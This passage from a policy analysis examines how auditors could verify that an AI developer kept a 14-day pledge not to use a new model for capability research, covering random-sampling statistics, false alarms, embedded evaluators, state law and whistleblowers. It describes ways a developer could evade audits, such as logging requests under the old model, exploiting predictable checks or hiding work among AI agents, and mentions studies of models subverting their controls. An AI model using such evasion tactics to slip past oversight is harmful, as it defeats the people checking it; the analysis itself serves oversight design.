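| Records checked | Upper bound on violating share if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
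| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 3,000 gives the same bound whether the developer has three million records or 17 billion. This makes sampling attractive for very large fleets. But the bound is a share of the records, and when the total is very large, even a small share can be a large number of records.

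### A fleet that serves 17 billion requests a day

The working draft applies the formula to a fleet of 200,000 chips that serves about 1.7 × 10^10 requests a day. It assumes the developer proves each sampled request with zkLLM, the zero-knowledge system described earlier, at about 108 proofs per chip per day. The last column below is each bound multiplied by the number of requests.

| Chips making proofs | Proofs a day | Upper bound after a clean day | Violating requests a day that the bound still allows |
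|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 110 | 2.7% | 459 million |
| 10 | about 1,100 | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | about 11,000 | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | about 108,000 | 0.0028% | 476,000 |

Checking a random sample of 3,000 requests would take about 28 chips. Even if the check found no violations, it could not rule out about 17 million violating requests a day. Checking 108,000 requests would occupy half a percent of the fleet, and a clean result still could not rule out roughly 476,000 violating requests a day.

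These proof rates are for a model with 13 billion parameters. For a model 100 times larger, the draft estimates that each proof would take ten times as long and that the fleet would serve about a hundredth as many requests. A thousand chips would then produce about 10,800 proofs a day, and a clean result would not rule out about 48,000 violating requests. This count is lower than for the smaller model, but each request would involve much more computation, so the remaining violations could still be harmful.

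The auditor can combine results from several days. If the auditor checks 3,000 requests on each of the 14 days and all 42,000 are clean, the bound falls to about 0.007 percent of all requests in the waiting period. That is still about 17 million requests, but over the whole period instead of each day. The bound is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't rule out that all 17 million were made on one afternoon.

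### When a small share is enough

Several proposals for auditing AI services rely on ordinary cheats having to cheat often. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells access to one model but secretly runs a cheaper one. Each substitution saves little, so the paper assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which people sell time on their own chips, and similarly assumes that a seller gains no more from a dishonest job than the price of that job.

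Capability research during a waiting period could be valuable even if it used only a tiny fraction of a developer's requests, because a single useful idea about training could be worth far more than the computing that produced it. Suppose 100 agents do prohibited research on the new model, each making 1,000 requests a day. Their 100,000 requests are 0.0006 percent of the fleet's traffic. An auditor who checks 3,000 random requests a day has less than a 2 percent chance of catching at least one of them in a day, and about a 22 percent chance over 14 days. With 108,000 checks a day, the chance is 47 percent in one day and more than 99.9 percent over 14 days.

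A large random audit could expose a research programme that runs for two weeks, but it would almost certainly miss a researcher who consulted the new model for an afternoon. If the researcher made 500 requests, even 108,000 checks a day would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding any of them.

The auditor can improve the odds by concentrating checks on the parts of the record where tampering would matter most, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests in its proposal for spot checks of training and inference. In a waiting period, those parts are the internal requests to the new model. If there are 10 million of these requests a day, including the agents' 100,000, then 1 percent are violations and 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

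This works only if the log records the right model for each request. If the developer logged the agents' requests under the old model, those requests would be scattered among the remaining 17 billion, and the auditor would need about 510,000 checks for the same chance of finding one.

### Sampling projects or chip-hours

The working draft favours small units, such as individual passes through the model, because many small checks give better statistics for the same amount of computing. But a single request often reveals little about its purpose, so an auditor trying to judge purpose may learn more from one complete project than from a thousand small units.

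*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whole "contributions". A contribution is a piece of research or engineering with a responsible person or team, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method, and may include hundreds of agent runs. Auditors would study the contribution, then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The audits are meant to check whether humans still understand what their AI systems are building, but contributions would also be a suitable unit for auditing what the work was for.

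If 5 percent of contributions would fail, 90 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 25 percent would fail, 17 audits give about the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues are looking for a widespread loss of understanding and recommend relying on warning signs to find rarer failures. A single breach is much harder to find at random. If one contribution out of 500 broke the rule, 90 audits would have only an 18 percent chance of including it.

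Dean and Larsen suggest choosing projects in proportion to their computing. If all 30 projects in one of their disclosures turned out to be correctly classified, the formula would still allow 9.5 percent of the sampled computing to be in the wrong category. In their example disclosure, research outside capability work gets 4 percent of the computing, or 8,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000, so the 9.5 percent would be 760 chips. A project using eight of the 8,000 chips would have only a 3 percent chance of appearing among the 30.

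Weighting a random audit by chip-hours makes sense for a limit on computing, where larger projects matter more. Under a ban on using a particular model, it makes auditors least likely to check small projects, where a good idea may start. Fraud detection has a similar problem. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses random audits to decide when software may handle cases without human review, and warns that its guarantee limits the number of errors but not their value. Financial auditors can look up the amount of a transaction, but nobody can look up the value of a research idea. An auditor of AI projects would therefore probably have to combine a random sample with projects chosen for their subject.

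During a two-week wait, so few projects may use the new model that the auditor can examine all of them. The auditor would then need to sample only to check that no other project used it.

### Tests that miss violations

If a test catches only a fraction s of the violations it examines, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − p × s)^n.

A test that misses half of all violations therefore needs about twice as many checks. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the company cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test catches only 1 percent of the dishonest answers it checks. In that case p × s is 0.001, and about 3,000 checks still catch the company with 95 percent probability. If the company cheated on 0.001 percent of requests, the same test would need about 30 million checks.

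The formula assumes that misses are independent of each other. But a classifier may miss a particular disguise every time, in which case s is close to zero for work disguised that way and a larger sample hardly helps. The auditor would need a different kind of test, or could run newer software on the stored records later. The working draft recommends rechecking the records because a cheater can't be sure what future software will recognise.

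### Tests that accuse the innocent

The example in *IMMACULATE* assumes that the test gives no false alarms, but real tests do give some. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 3,000 checks of permitted work would produce about 30 false alarms. Kimpson's monitor of a chip's electric current had a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent on its two test-day runs, and a test with that rate would produce about 18.

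Suppose that 0.1 percent of the records are violations and that the test catches 90 percent of them. The auditor can expect two or three true alarms in addition to the 30 false ones. The auditor can't detect them from the total, because an innocent developer would also have about 20 to 40 alarms by chance. It would take roughly 50,000 checks for the extra alarms to stand out from ordinary variation. Even then, the developer could argue that the test's false-alarm rate was 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, which would account for nearly the same number of extra alarms. The auditor therefore has to investigate individual alarms.

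Lin and Zhang show that more checking can't make up for a test that is too unreliable. In their market, sellers receive payment after a delay and lose all pending earnings if a check finds that they cheated. Checks have to be frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so frequent that false accusations cost honest sellers more than they will tolerate. Both limits change in the same proportion as pending earnings grow, so a suitable rate of checking exists only if

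f / d ≤ ε / γ.

Here f is the false-alarm rate, d is the detection rate, ε is the share of income that an honest seller will accept losing, and γ is the gain from cheating as a fraction of the job's price. If d is 90 percent, ε is 1 percent and γ is 1, then f can be at most 0.9 percent. If f is 1 percent, no rate of checking works, no matter how large the network is or how long the delay.

By the same reasoning, the requirement is much stricter when the prohibited research is valuable. If one prohibited job were worth 100 times its price, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.009 percent. This limit applies only to automatic penalties. Lin and Zhang note that appeals and human review lower the effective false-alarm rate, and an audit of a waiting period would need both.

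### Who or what caused the alarm?

An alarm, such as a hash mismatch, can have an innocent cause. The working draft calls this the attribution problem and cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments escalate on ambiguous evidence.

One of the critics who warned that a cheater could hide among false alarms argued that this undermines deterrence by random sampling, because the threat of being caught even once works only if an alarm means cheating. The critic added that the test's error rate limits what any investigation can establish, so this isn't only a political question to settle later.

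The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The agreed investigation should become more detailed at each stage and end in a finding of either error or malice, but the draft leaves the details open. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, roughly from mild to severe:

- The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those that arms control researchers have recommended.
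- It investigates the suspicious team, site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more of its records.
- It receives more information than usual. A test that normally reports only yes or no might give details, or people might inspect records that only software had read before.
- In extreme cases, the developer shuts down some or all of its chips during the investigation.
- The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, even though the evidence remains ambiguous.

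Partial penalties directly address the critic's objection because they are meant to stop a developer from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one. But they also punish some honest developers, who would have to accept that risk in advance.

Escalation helps only if the later steps provide better evidence than the alarm did. That seems realistic for an auditor embedded in an American company, who could read 30 transcripts a day and ask the engineers about the odd ones. Getting better evidence is much harder between rival states, because each step may expose secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm. An investigation also can't settle a good-faith disagreement about whether the work was capability research, so the rule would have to specify who decides.

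### Conditions for a valid sample

All of these calculations assume that the list the auditor samples from, called the sampling frame, is complete. If 1 percent of the developer's computing is missing from the log, a clean sample of 3,000 records provides no information about that 1 percent. The 0.1 percent bound still holds for the log, but not for everything the developer did. The auditor therefore has to account for the developer's chips before the sample can support much of a conclusion about all of its computing.

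The International Atomic Energy Agency makes the same distinction in nuclear inspections, checking separately that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from this division when they drew up their subgoals. When the agency finds something ambiguous, it commonly has the facility's physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive. An AI auditor can recount the chips but can't go back and measure last week's computing, so it depends more on records made at the time.

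A developer can also shrink the list without leaving an obvious gap. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in 12 rounds. One strategy was to base some reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000. When the reported figure is around 40 percent, random variation is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 with 100, so a 5-point exaggeration goes unnoticed in the smaller sample. Their remedy was to flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The corresponding precaution for a waiting period would be to fix the categories of exempt records beforehand and monitor their size.

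The company also must not be able to predict which records the auditor will check. In another of the simulations, the auditor checked four of the 12 rounds and the company knew which four. It told the truth in those and exaggerated in the other eight, so the auditor saw no discrepancy. A policy of checking every later round after one suspicious result didn't help, because no checked round looked suspicious. Choosing the rounds at random didn't help either as long as the company knew the choice. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random choice private, discrepancies appeared in the checked rounds. The simulations used invented data, but an auditor who always examined the log on Mondays would miss discrepancies in the same way.

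Finally, the developer must commit to its records before anyone selects the sample. Otherwise it could correct the chosen entries and leave the rest alone. Baker and colleagues warn that sampling while the work is going on could let a developer change what it does in response. Lin and Zhang avoid this by publishing a random number only after the deadline for logging jobs. A fixed formula then combines this number with each record's hash to determine which records to check. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the party in charge can't quietly spare a favoured seller. An auditor paid by the developer could use the same method to show that it hadn't avoided awkward records.

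If the developer can't produce a selected record, the auditor has to count that as a failed check and not draw a replacement. Otherwise, the developer could avoid detection by deliberately failing to produce incriminating records. For the same reason, Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop cases chosen at the auditors' discretion but not those chosen at random.

The formula applies if the auditor picks 3,000 records individually at random from the whole list, even if the violations are bunched together. It doesn't apply if the auditor picks three blocks of 1,000 consecutive records. If the violations all happened within one hour, for example, a block that doesn't overlap that hour misses all of them, so the sample is closer to three checks than 3,000. This could be a problem with the network taps in the working draft if the verifier has to request long stretches of traffic.

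The auditor may also need records outside the sample. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting confidential data by storing only a small random sample, which the verifier would choose from hashes without seeing the contents. This would be enough for the basic calculation, but an auditor who found something suspicious couldn't examine related records because the developer would have deleted them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model, so cost is no reason to delete it. For a 14-day wait, it seems better to keep everything until the audit and any investigations have ended.

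## Evaluators, employees, documents and legal liability

Even complete records may not show an auditor why someone ran a job, and no sample can include work that the developer never recorded. The people who did the work usually know its purpose and whether any of it went unrecorded. An engineer can explain that the team wanted a data filter to raise scores in mathematics, and a colleague may remember a project that never appeared in the log. Employees can also help an auditor distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach, for example by recalling that a manager had warned the team not to use the new model.

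*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and says that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. But people forget, misunderstand and lie, so an auditor would have to check what they say against the transcripts and job logs.

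### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step to making any slowdown commitment verifiable. The idea is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models as they are trained, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Accenture's work will include testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

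Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Both announcements came before the 14-day pledge, so neither assigns anyone to check it, but the evaluators' general task of verifying commitments seems broad enough to cover it. To check the pledge, they would have to see who could use the new model, read what those people and their agents asked it to do, and question the teams involved.

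METR has already done one detailed study inside Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also reviewed staff surveys and data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The study estimated how much AI had accelerated research overall, whereas checking a waiting period would require finding out which model had worked on particular projects.

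Access to private documents did allow METR to correct what Anthropic had said publicly. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

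An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Outside reviewers can find errors in a company's account of itself, but in these cases the company had given them the documents that contained the evidence.

The public sees less than the evaluators do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Transcripts of capability research would be at least as sensitive, so after a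 waiting period the public would probably see METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them.

### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

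Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods used to align or control it or its successors. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

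For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results, monitoring records and access to researchers. The pilot therefore covers internal use, but only to find out whether models act against OpenAI's wishes. If a new model designed a better training method for its successor as instructed, it would not be acting against those wishes, so Apollo would have no reason to report it.

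Apollo still faces a problem much like verifying a waiting period. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says developers should be able to claim, among other things, that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Proving this negative requires broad access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for a definitive finding.

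The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say in conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. This would be a serious limitation during a waiting period, because there may be no independent confirmation of an engineer's explanation of why a job ran.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get additional access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board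 will receive the full findings. A model in its waiting period would often be internal-only, so the public might learn nothing about it from the evaluators.

The other two agreements don't cover the purpose of internal work either. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

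Evaluators could extend this work to a waiting period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. A check of the waiting period would also have to cover every deployment. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Anthropic could, for example, ask METR to test the claim that no capability team used the new model before a certain date.

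### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites them as a precedent for permanent auditors inside AI companies, and Kwon and Casper note that the inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data.

The inspectors work for a government regulator, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that the companies negotiated. The inspectors also apply established technical rules, while Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

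Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it is paying its own evaluator, Accenture. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better.

Chiodo worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A nuclear inspector may also become friendly with the people at a plant, but the plant's owner can't end the inspections by declining to renew a contract.

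### Other evidence from staff and documents

Scher's catalogue includes several other mechanisms that rely on people or documents. The table gives Scher's assessments, which assume an international halt to capability research.

| Mechanism | Precedent | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid them over $2 billion since 2010 | Well established, not very intrusive, and likely among the best ways to find covert projects |
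| Interviews | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility | Straightforward to introduce |
| Statements signed by several employees | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify financial reports | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
| AI-assisted code review | Companies already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws | Among the best methods for declared organisations, but hard to prove that it happens every time |
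| Registered research plans | Ethics boards review studies on people, and the US drug regulator reviews clinical trials | Mainly prevents accidental breaches; the effects of research are hard to predict |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | None named | Can show only that an investigation is needed |

Whistleblowers can reveal work that was never recorded, but only if they recognise it as a breach. An employee who sees the new model rewriting training code might assume it is for a safety project. Scher suggests teaching researchers the rules and the reporting channels. annawang's rule would be easier to teach, because it would prohibit almost any internal use other than safety testing.

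Interviews can reach people who would never come forward, but the evaluator has to choose the right people. If five of 5,000 employees know about a breach, interviewing 15 at random would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of including one of them. The evaluator would do much better to separately interview the employees who have access to the new model and compare their accounts.

Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no prohibited research is active or planned. To make a false statement, the company would need five people who were willing to lie or unaware of the work. Finding unaware employees is easy if a project is small, so the signatories should include people likely to know about it, such as the engineers who run the new model's servers.

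During a waiting period, AI-assisted code review has the same weakness as inspecting large training runs, because people or older models may have legitimately produced a new algorithm. The reviewer would need a reliable record of which model wrote each change.

Requiring developers to register their plans makes any unregistered project a breach. It also makes it harder for a developer to blame a breach on a misunderstanding. If a developer registers a project accurately and the verifier approves it by mistake, the verifier has made the error.

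### Unexplained gains in the next model

If capability research is supposed to have stopped everywhere, a model that is unexpectedly better than its predecessors suggests that someone has continued the research. Scher proposes independent tests for such gains, which would be useful when inspectors can't see much of the development process.

A gain is much weaker evidence under a waiting period because the developer may keep improving its models by other means. Even a surprisingly large gain could come from better data, a successful experiment by people, or more computing power. Scher points out that researchers can't reliably predict how such inputs affect capabilities. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes their scores less reliable.

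METR's study shows how imprecise such measurements are even with help from the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When it included models from other companies, the estimate was 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

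If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one, a developer that secretly uses it throughout a 14-day waiting period gains the equivalent of 2.8 extra days of research. No available test could detect a gain that small in the next model, let alone establish which model had produced it. A normal test result wouldn't prove compliance either, because prohibited research can fail.

An unexpected gain could still give an evaluator reason to ask the developer to trace it to particular experiments and show when each idea arose and which model worked on it. The answers, checked against dated records, might provide evidence of a breach.

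### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must also send the state confidential summaries about internal use every quarter. Developers don't have to provide the underlying test data, and the law doesn't require an independent check of the summaries.

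New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must register, although Kwon and Casper note that registration doesn't show regulators which systems a developer runs internally. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors check whether a company follows its published framework, they could check whether it observes a waiting period included in that framework.

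None of these laws imposes a waiting period, so a developer wouldn't break them merely by using a new model for capability research on the fifth day. But a false statement about that use might be illegal. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their own frameworks. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait in its framework and then falsely said it had complied, the prohibition would probably apply. If the promise appeared only in an essay, the state would have to show that the false statement concerned catastrophic risk.

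The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly believed a project was safety research would have a defence. This is another reason to define the prohibited work clearly. New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. If a breach were worth $100 million to the developer, as in the earlier example, such a fine alone wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Deterrence would have to come mostly from damage to the company's reputation.

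SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A capability researcher who saw a colleague misuse the new model might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report violations of the law, but breaking a voluntary pledge may not violate the law. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

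Securities law may offer another route to legal liability. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Public companies may not mislead investors about material facts, which are facts a reasonable investor would consider important. A false statement about the waiting period could break this rule, although a company might argue that a few hours of prohibited research were too minor to matter. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in eligible cases, so an employee could have a much stronger financial reason to report a securities violation than a broken pledge.

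Amodei's proposed law would close part of this gap by requiring a waiting period and embedded evaluators. The prohibited use itself could then be illegal, so the state wouldn't need to show that the company had lied about it.

### Risk reports on internal use

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a common format for the internal-use reports that these laws require. The format is designed to fit SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

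A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would describe the safeguards and remaining risks, and argue that the deployment was safe. Information about possible threats from the developer's staff would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

A report at the start of internal use would be especially useful for checking a waiting period, because regulators would then know when to begin checking. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A 14-day wait could have begun and ended before outsiders knew that the model existed.

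The format covers dangers from internal use, so a report could be complete without mentioning capability research. A developer could add the date training ended, the checkpoint's hash, the teams allowed to use the model and the work they might do with it. Regulators could later compare these statements with the company's records.

The developer would still be describing its own conduct. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said of AI companies that "we can't trust them completely" to report on the safety of their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He added that companies' published safety tests may not represent how they use the models. A signed report has more value if someone can inspect the records behind it and punish false statements.

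### Small teams, AI agents and intrusive monitoring

Fewer people can keep a secret more easily. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If k people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.95^k.

This is about 92 percent with 50 people, 23 percent with five and 10 percent with two. The figures for larger groups are probably too high, because teammates influence one another and may all own shares in the company.

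AI agents reduce the number of people who would need to know about prohibited work. Scher estimates that the work of thousands or tens of thousands of people could matter for frontier development, but expects AI systems to take over much of it. A researcher directing 100 agents might do the work of a whole team without any colleague noticing. The evaluator would then have fewer people to interview and would depend more on the agents' transcripts. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people.

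Even employee-like access may not reveal a secret project, because most employees wouldn't know about it. Evaluators also have limited time and staff. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how companies develop their models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't properly audit work that none of them understands.

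Companies could monitor their staff more closely. Scher considers software that records activity on work devices, secured rooms without personal phones, and even polygraphs, although scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. These measures could expose trade secrets, and governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Such surveillance seems excessive for a 14-day pledge when an evaluator could concentrate on the accounts and machines that can reach the new model. It could also discourage whistleblowers, because managers may be able to use records of employees' messages and meetings to find out who has spoken to an evaluator.
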